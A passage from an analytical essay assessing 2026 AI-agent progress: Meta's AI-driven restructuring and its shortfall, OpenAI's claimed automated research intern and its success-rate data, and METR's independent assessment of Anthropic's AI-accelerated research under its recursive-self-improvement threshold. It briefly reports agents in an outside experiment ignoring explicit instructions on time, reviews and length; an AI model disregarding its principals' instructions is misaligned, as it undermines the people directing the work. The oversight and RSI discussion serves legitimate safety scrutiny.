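| 80% | 44% | Meta's heaviest users of AI coding tools |
| 150% | 60% | The largest cuts in Project OT |

The average gain in output that Meta reported in January would have made up for the May layoffs twice over, but not for the losses in the teams Gergely describes. After the 60% cut, each remaining team member would have needed to produce 150% more by November, ten months after Meta reported that the average engineer had gained 30% in about a year. Unless these teams dropped much of their work, the plan could succeed only if agents' contribution grew much faster.

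Agents were only one reason for the cuts. In March, SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) cited Reuters' sources as saying that Meta wanted to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and prepare for automated work. At the town hall, Zuckerberg mentioned a third motive, saying that in January and February his "top people" had worried that Meta would not adapt fast enough. Meta might therefore have made some of the cuts even if it had expected less from agents.

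Meta's capital spending, expected to reach up to $145 billion in 2026, depended even less on quick gains inside the company. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview, Zuckerberg recalled committing "like $100 billion, $200 billion" at the end of 2025, before he had seen the models it would pay for. He was betting on products that Meta would sell for years, and he did not cut the budget after his disappointment in July. In October Meta raised the low end of its forecast for 2026 from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the high end unchanged.

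### Agents at other companies

Agents elsewhere kept advancing between March and June. METR's 16-hour result for Claude Mythos Preview dates from that spring, which also included the first month in which agents at Anthropic worked more hours than people.

These results do not contradict Zuckerberg, because he was comparing agents with Meta's expectations, not with their earlier pace. He said executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code at the planning stage. If they expected such tools to let four people do the work of ten by November, agents could have improved as fast as before and still disappointed them. The results are therefore strong evidence against a general slowdown, but agents everywhere may still have improved more slowly than Meta had hoped.

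### Meta's own models and tools

Meta was behind its main rivals in these months. Gergely ranks Muse Spark, which Meta released in April, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5, though ahead of Google's models. The comparison with Opus 5 is a little unfair, since Anthropic released it three weeks after the town hall. But Meta (2026) also implies a lag in its third-quarter results, where it calls Muse Wonder, launched in October, "our first frontier model".

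Meta also had problems with its effort to train agents on office work. In April it installed software on US employees' computers that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements as training data, and told them they could not opt out. It paused the program in June while it investigated the exposure of sensitive data. At the town hall, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth said that participation would be voluntary if the program restarted.

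A weak model would help explain why Meta had no leading agent to sell that spring. It would explain less about the productivity of Meta's engineers if they could use other companies' models, and the executives' enthusiasm for Claude Code suggests that the plan counted on such tools. Meta also had internal tools for using agents at work. PC Gamer's *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI co-CEO* described some of them in March, including My Claw, which searches an employee's files and chat logs and communicates with colleagues and their agents.

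### From more code to better products

Politis reports that code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose 220% in a year, according to a post by Bosworth, while changes that reached users rose only 36%. The 36% rise is close to the 30% gain in output per engineer that Li had reported in January. The measures differ, but the similarity fits Zuckerberg's description of progress that continued without accelerating.

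Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%. Changes that reached users rose 36%, so incidents per change rose only about 3% (1.40 / 1.36 = 1.03). These figures are therefore poor evidence that AI-assisted changes were more dangerous. But staff time per incident rose about 21% (1.70 / 1.40 = 1.21), as one would expect if the people who knew the systems had left.

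Gergely reports that product and infrastructure teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labeling, which means preparing examples for a model to learn from. Some of those engineers knew things that nobody else on their team knew. He also argues that a team needs at least six engineers to take turns responding to urgent failures, and a pod has fewer than that. By June at least 11 units had adopted pods. Favorable answers in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55% over the period.

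The reorganization cannot fully explain the shortfall, because the layoffs took place on 20 May and could have affected only the last six weeks of Zuckerberg's "at least" four months. Internal data had already begun to suggest before the layoffs that agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta hoped for. It is more plausible that writing code had become faster while reviewing it, testing it and deciding what to release had not. New pods and managers with up to 50 staff would then have made this existing bottleneck worse.

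Such a bottleneck also reflects a limit of the agents, however. If they could have tested and released changes reliably, Meta would have needed fewer people for those steps. Separating the two causes would require comparing Meta with a similar company that used the same agents without reorganizing. Overall, the numbers fit a failure to turn code into products better than a general slowdown, with Meta's weaker models as a contributing cause.

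Zuckerberg's decision to cancel the November layoffs adds little to this evidence, because Reuters could not determine what changed his mind. By then, employees were in open revolt and some investors were questioning the spending on AI. In a June memo reported in Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*, he wrote that creating new roles had let Meta shrink teams knowing it could "transfer some people back". Meta later let some of the reassigned engineers return.

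### What happened in the three-to-six-month window

By Meta's earnings call on 21 October, Zuckerberg sounded much happier. "Our investments are paying off," he said in the results. Meta had launched a personal agent, also called Muse, on 8 September. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had started using it. About 25% of users used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, and shopping was the most common use.

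Muse had barely begun to earn money. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* calls significant revenue from it "almost purely theoretical" and quotes Zuckerberg telling analysts, "This will take some time." Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reports that Li expected the company's AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027. That is almost certainly after the window closes.

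Meta had already incurred the costs. Its capital spending rose to $34.9 billion in the third quarter, from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

Meta said other parts of its AI spending were paying off. ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) quotes Li as saying that AI already brought in substantial extra advertising revenue through better recommendations and higher engagement. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier at prices 14% higher, which accounts for about 25 points of its 26% revenue growth (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). But AI that chooses posts and ads is not an agent in the sense Zuckerberg had discussed in July.

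Revenue per employee also doesn't show how much agents contributed. It rose 48%, because revenue rose 26% while headcount fell 15%. An advertising business can achieve that by raising ad prices and cutting staff, even if agents contribute nothing.

In late November, employees gave a less favorable account of how AI was working at Meta. Some content moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, and staff said the AI systems replacing people were making errors on a large scale, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Meta replied that its newest systems made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers in internal tests, a figure nobody outside the company has verified. Both accounts could be true, because if the 13% refers to errors per decision, the total number of errors still rises once the systems make over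 15% more decisions than people did.

At the end of November 2026 the window was still open, and Zuckerberg did not appear to have returned publicly to his July remark. The window closes on about 2 January 2027. If a popular new product counts as a "more significant benefit", his expectation has already been met. If he meant that agents would make Meta's own staff markedly more productive, Muse's user numbers and the company's revenue cannot confirm it. New figures for the measures Bosworth used would be a much better test, particularly if changes reaching users grew well beyond 36% without a matching rise in incidents.

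### What an outsider can infer

Zuckerberg's statement is good evidence that Meta's leaders expected more from agents in early 2026 than they got by July. They had planned a restructuring around that expectation, and he was admitting a serious mistake to the people it had affected. But he had a reason to play agents down, since many listeners feared that agents would replace them.

An outsider cannot tell from Meta's statement how fast agents in general were improving, because Zuckerberg gave no measure and Meta's expectation was unusually demanding. The episode is more useful for forecasts about jobs. A company with ample money, thousands of engineers and a strong wish to automate could not show within six months that agents would let it cut teams by 60%. That should make similar cuts at other large companies within a year seem less likely, but only slightly, because Meta is a single case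 and its reorganization caused problems of its own. It should hardly change forecasts of agents' benchmark scores.

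## OpenAI's target of an automated research intern

Zuckerberg never said how much he had expected from agents, but in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set a target month for having an AI system that could work as a research intern. When that month came, OpenAI announced that it had one.

### What OpenAI announced in October 2025

Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the plan on a livestream on 28 October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman as saying "we think it is plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In a written summary, he called these "internal goals" and said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. He also warned that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

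These were hedged targets, but within days The Information described the two dates as Pachocki's "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected to have.

Altman and Pachocki described the 2028 system only roughly and said very little about the intern. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, the later system would be capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean entire projects. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that Pachocki cautioned that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

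### Whether the definition changed

By March 2026, OpenAI had said that its "autonomous" intern would be able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

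| Date | The system | Its tasks | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Intern-level" assistant on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Not specified | Not specified |
| March 2026 | "Autonomous" intern | Would take a person a few days | Not specified, but "autonomous" suggests a small one |
| September 2026 | "Research intern" | Well-defined, and including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Directs the work |

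OpenAI had not defined the goal in October 2025. It filled in the details later, and most of those it added after March made the goal easier. "Under human direction" replaced "autonomous", and "well-defined" excluded the work of turning a vague problem into a task. OpenAI also dropped the GPUs from the description. One detail, the reference to a skilled researcher, made the goal slightly harder, because such a researcher gets more done in a few days than an average person would.

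Most people who heard the word "intern" in 2025 would probably accept these limits, because a human intern also gets a defined task from a supervisor who checks on the work. The lack of a required success rate is a more serious problem. An agent meets the definition whether it completes one in ten three-day tasks or nine in ten.

### The evidence OpenAI gave in September

OpenAI did not say which measurement determined whether it had met the target. Much of its evidence concerned how heavily its researchers used agents. In mid-August, its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025,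 but the company had also acquired much more computing power.

Fortune (2026) overstated a smaller piece of evidence from OpenAI. It reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours, the sessions at which they helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now did much of that work. OpenAI had written that attendance fell at several teams' office hours and that one team had stopped holding them.

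The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an agentic AI classifier to judge from work sessions whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. It also grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person, which was estimated rather than timed. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But in the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

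Those interventions don't count against the claim, because an intern works under direction. The evidence has a bigger gap on longer tasks. OpenAI's definition mentions tasks of a few days, but its text discusses no success rate for tasks longer than eight hours, which is one working day. Outsiders therefore have to take the claim about multi-day tasks largely on trust.

### The November figures

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November under the same main title. This report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The better test of an intern would be the rate at which agents and researchers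 together complete tasks. If half of the successes on the longer tasks still needed help in October, that combined rate would have been about 70%.

The rates also vary widely by type of work:

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
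| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The broader categories in this table, such as communication and analysis, cover August to October. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures for technical questions and for building environments. Some of the gaps may come from task length, because the table does not match tasks by how long they would take a person.

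Sessions with unclear results add further uncertainty. In September OpenAI left them out, along with data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If 30 sessions in 100 had unclear results and the agent succeeded in 32 of the other 70, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI also updated its method before November, as Naam notes, so one should not combine the two reports' figures into a single trend.

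Infobae reports that OpenAI warned its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement. The September report makes that likely. It shows agent use growing in every category between January and August, with notable increases for technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at which agents perform best.

Suppose there are only two kinds of task, and agents succeed at 80% of the easy kind and 20% of the hard kind without ever improving. For a shift in delegation alone to raise overall success from 23% to 46%, the easy kind would have to grow from 5% of all tasks to 43% in seven months. The use of agents for research code also grew during the year, so a shift in delegation probably accounts for some of the rise but not most of it. But as researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would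 make the agents appear to improve less than they did.

### Fast and slow progress from the same four numbers

The four percentages by task length are enough to estimate a real-work horizon, meaning a time horizon based on tasks that staff delegate. The calculation below, which is not OpenAI's, takes the curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted to benchmark tasks, logit(p) = b × log2(h50 / t), and applies it to the two length groups.

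The calculation uses one length for each group, the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. That midpoint is √(2 × 4) = 2.83 hours for the two-to-four-hour group and √(4 × 8) = 5.66 hours for the four-to-eight-hour group. The second length is twice the first, so b is the difference between the two log-odds.

For March:

- logit(0.23) = −1.208 and logit(0.13) = −1.901, so b = 0.693.
- log2(h50 / 2.83) = −1.208 / 0.693 = −1.74, so the 50% horizon is 2.83 × 2^(−1.74) = 0.84 hours, or 51 minutes.
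- The 80% horizon is ln(4) / 0.693 = 2.0 doublings lower, at 13 minutes.

For October:

- logit(0.46) = −0.160 and logit(0.35) = −0.619, so b = 0.459.
- log2(h50 / 2.83) = −0.160 / 0.459 = −0.35, so the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours.
- The 80% horizon is ln(4) / 0.459 = 3.0 doublings lower, at 16 minutes.

| | March | October | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 5 months |
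| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

The arithmetic is correct in both rows, but they give different pictures of progress. The first shows agents improving about as fast as they do on METR's benchmark. In the second, a researcher can rely on agents for a quarter of an hour, with little change since the spring.

The two rows differ because the curve became flatter. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, as the fitted chances of success show:

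| Task length in human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 63% |
| 2.83 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 5.66 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 24 hours (three working days) | 3% | 17% |

Agents' success rate on 15-minute tasks was already close to 80% in March, so a gain of four percentage points took them past 80% and moved the 80% horizon only slightly. The 50% horizon moved more because it falls at task lengths where the gains were much larger. In OpenAI's data, the choice of success rate therefore changes both the level of the trend and its speed. On METR's benchmark, the two horizons have grown at almost the same pace, so the choice changes the level but hardly affects the speed.

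The relevant row depends on what happens after a failure. A researcher who can spot a bad result in two minutes and start again gets a lot out of an agent that succeeds half the time. If the mistake would surface only after a week of training, even an 80% success rate may be too low. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success rate in METR's chart is a low bar and that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. OpenAI's staff describe the same problem, saying that work an agent reports as finished can contain errors that take people a lot of time to correct.

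### How far to trust the calculation

The calculation fits a curve through two points, so the fit is always exact and can't show whether the curve has the wrong shape. October's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is fairly reliable because it falls within the range of the shorter group. March's 50% horizon of 51 minutes is below that range, and the 80% horizons are far below it, where the calculation uses no data.

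The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in October's success rate on the longer tasks. If that rate were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and if it were 38%, less than 7 minutes. A better result on long tasks would make agents appear to have become less reliable since March, because it flattens the curve. The same changes move the 50% horizon only between 2.3 and 2.0 hours.

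The fitted curves for March and October also cross at a task length of about eight minutes. On shorter tasks, the October agents would be worse than the March ones, which is hard to believe and suggests the true curve bends somewhere below two hours.

OpenAI's more detailed figures support a low 80% horizon. Naam, who uses them to compare real work with benchmarks, estimates it at 16 minutes after raising OpenAI's own number to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. The unadjusted value must be lower, so the two-group calculation, which makes no such allowance, is probably slightly too high for October. The agreement between the estimates supports the October level but is weaker evidence about growth since March, because the March estimate is also an extrapolation.

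Even a correct 80% horizon of 16 minutes would be easy to misread, because it averages over very different kinds of work. Agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks, many of which probably last longer than 16 minutes, and would fail at many shorter inference-code tasks. When success depends more on the type of task than on its length, a curve that predicts success from length is flat and gives a short 80% horizon. Errors in the estimated task lengths have the same effect because they mix up some long and short tasks.

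### Whether OpenAI met its goal

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to announce success. It cites the same 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, a post about what customers can do with its products. But it also published results that make its agents look worse, such as the 25% for inference code, which it would have left out if it were interested only in advertising.

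OpenAI's surveys offer the most direct comparison with a human assistant. Infobae reports that in one, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another, of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These are strong preferences for a system meant to work at the level of an intern. But the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, and the questions were hypothetical.

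The agents do cost more than an intern. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less, but another company would have to budget roughly this much to match its researchers' use.

The closest outside test gave a worse result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the experiment covered only two cases. Open-ended questions are also outside OpenAI's definition of the intern, so most of the agents'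 failings, such as dropping promising ideas because of poor data, count against the researcher planned for 2028 rather than the intern. But the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be, which an intern working under direction should be able to follow.

OpenAI probably met the goal by its own definition. Agents at the company were completing well-defined tasks under direction by September, and at least one of those tasks would very likely have taken a skilled researcher a few days. That definition sets a low bar, and a stricter one might require an agent to complete half of all three-day tasks without help. The fitted curve puts the share at 17% for October. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach 24 hours, or three working days, in about March 2028, a year and a half after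 the intern was due. That date depends on a trend drawn from two points in time and on extending the curve well beyond eight hours.

OpenAI deserves only modest credit for the statement as a forecast. Altman had called the goal plausible, so a failure would hardly have counted against him, and the company could settle the details after it knew what its agents could do. The announcement is still some evidence that the company's planning was realistic. If its agents had been useless for research in September 2026, OpenAI would have found it difficult to defend even a generous definition of a research intern, and the November data would look very different.

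### What remains for March 2028

The automated researcher is a much larger step, because people at OpenAI still supply most of the judgment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the researchers who worked on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas.

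OpenAI's models also show no clear jump in their rate of improvement. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI's own index shows the best models gaining 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate would be 17% faster, but the two indices combine different benchmarks, and iXBT notes that OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version.

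The wording of the 2028 target has also started to change. In October 2025 the system was to deliver larger projects "autonomously". In September 2026 OpenAI wrote of a researcher that "can work under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible, since a supervisor can leave a capable researcher alone for months, but the second also fits a system that needs help every day. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that the goal was to have a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". If OpenAI publishes that definition well before the deadline, with a set of projects, a required success rate, a limit on human help and an outside judge, forecasters will be able to score this target in a way they never could score the intern target.

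## Anthropic's research speed-up and METR's investigation

OpenAI announced its research intern in the month it had named. Anthropic's public statements may have lagged behind its actual progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but an outside investigation published in November suggests that AI was already close to doing so, and may have done it.

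### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. The concern is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each model helps build a better successor that does even more of the work on the next one. Each round would leave people less time to check a new model before it starts work on its successor.

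A company crosses the threshold when AI doubles the speed of its research. Doubling the speed by hiring more people would not count.

### What Anthropic said before November

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

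METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. That criticism seems fair. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it suspected that this was slightly high. It might therefore have put the chance of having reached two at 40%, while most readers of "not yet" would have guessed a much lower chance.

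In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Two more figures appeared in the technical documents that accompany new Claude models.

| When | Where | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2, possibly above |
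| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Before METR's report | Card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's benchmark estimate | 1.9 |

The last three rows are not a series, so the rise across them does not show that the speed-up was growing. The first is only a lower bound. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

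### How METR investigated

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff.

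*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, headcount, records of which staff had produced which advances, and spending on agents over time. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Midway through the investigation, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its findings rest on records and interviews.

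METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticized the company's redactions. Despite these incentives to be lenient, METR criticized Anthropic's public report. However, a finding of rapid progress may have been less awkward for Anthropic than it looks, because the company was about to sell shares to the public.

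### A steeper line since October 2025

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

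That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out uncertainty about how to convert benchmark results into index points, which matters more as models approach a perfect score. On the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, going from 90% to 95% on a test represents as much added ability as going from 50% to 68%. A different assumption about how many very hard tasks the test contains would give a different answer.

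When METR varied its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 means hardly any acceleration. The benchmark scores alone therefore make a speed-up likely but do not establish its size.

METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had reason to doubt such a result beforehand, because gains tend to get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. A much faster pace would therefore probably require a large increase in something else.

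### A slow baseline, or catching up

A growth ratio can be high because the recent rate is fast or because the earlier rate was slow. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate of the ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.4. If the recent rate is the same in both calculations, the earlier rate must be about 36% faster in the second (1.9 / 1.4 = 1.36).

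Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the 1.9 is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with those developers misleading and 1.9 the better figure for Anthropic.

The lower figure would also fit a company that had been catching up. Suppose the industry's best models gain a steady 14 points a year while one developer's models gain 10. After two years, the developer is 8 points behind. It then learns from what has worked elsewhere and gains 19 points a year, which closes the gap in about 19 months. The developer's pace has nearly doubled, though the industry's best models have improved no faster than before.

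Anthropic's unreleased models are the best evidence against this account. Rodriguez reports that three of them are better than any public model, so they were not catching up with one. Adding them also made a lasting change of pace seem more plausible than a single jump. But other developers have unreleased models too, and METR investigated only Anthropic. Catching up could still explain some of the acceleration in late 2025, but it becomes a weaker explanation with each later model.

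### Progress on tasks that are easy to grade

The index mostly covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Research also involves choosing a question, noticing that a result is suspicious and dropping an unpromising line of work. An AI's rate of improvement could double on the gradable tasks without changing on these other parts of research.

METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks for this reason. But it also reports that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Neither point provides an estimate for messier work. In OpenAI's figures, its agents' success on delegated research tasks varied widely with the type of work, which is a reason for caution here.

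### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but compute had also been growing during the slower period.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that such causes cannot explain why the acceleration lasted. That argument is weaker for hiring, which can continue for years, than for a one-time breakthrough. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

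The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to Anthropic putting more into research. This is plausible, since the company's headcount grew by a factor of 5.6 between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If the pace of research grew with the 0.4 power of headcount, a made-up but moderate assumption, the increase in headcount alone would double the pace (5.6^0.4 = 2.0). With a power of 0.2, the pace would rise by 41%.

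But this calculation probably overstates the effect of hiring. Many of the new employees do not do research, and some arrived during METR's baseline period. If discoveries keep getting harder, a company must also add people just to keep its pace, so only hiring beyond that speeds it up. METR had the headcount data when it made its 80% guess. The two explanations also overlap, because money spent running agents is an input to research. An economist may attribute the resulting speed-up to higher spending, while METR attributes it to AI.

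The attribution decides whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase in pace, its contribution is smaller than the headline figure:

| Overall pace, where 1 is the earlier rate | Pace with only AI's share of the increase |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 |
| 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 |

By this calculation, AI alone doubles the pace only if the overall speed-up is at least 2.25 times, which is well within METR's range but above its best guess. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold in its policy. The calculation makes that less certain than "twice as fast" suggests, unless the policy counts the whole increase, including the part not due to AI.

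METR took a more cautious position in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. These judgements are compatible because the threshold serves as an early warning.

### Why "twelve times as productive" counts for little

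Anthropic's employees gave a far larger number in informal Slack polls, reporting in October that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. That is double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People voted with emoji reactions, which takes little thought, and none of them could observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR had already criticized a more formal Anthropic survey in its May review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

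Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, overall progress could speed up by much less. Suppose a project spends half its time on steps that people do with agents and half on waiting for training runs. If the first half goes 12 times as fast and the second doesn't change, the project finishes about 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). Making the first half go 100 times as fast would raise that only to 1.98.

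Extra experiments also tend to be less useful than the first ones. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. The skipped ideas were presumably the less promising ones, so ten times as many experiments would yield fewer than ten times as many useful results.

Kwa used code instead of opinions to estimate the speed-up. Under every economic model he tried, an eightfold rise in merged code implied that agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and no one else had checked his math. He estimated the output of each researcher, so the company's pace could have risen less.

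The interviews are more useful for learning how AI helps. Researchers described it mainly as an assistant that lets people do more. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some saw "signs of life". METR had warned in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked this situation, where AI greatly speeds up research well before it can do all of the research.

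### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the removed material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence.

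Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drove the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

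His argument is reasonable for training methods but less convincing for a summary such as the share of progress due to hiring, which would help a rival much less. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether they would have reached 80% or 40% from the same records. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

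The redactions make it especially hard to assess whether progress will accelerate further. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more details, which are among the redacted parts.

### Forecasters who expected less

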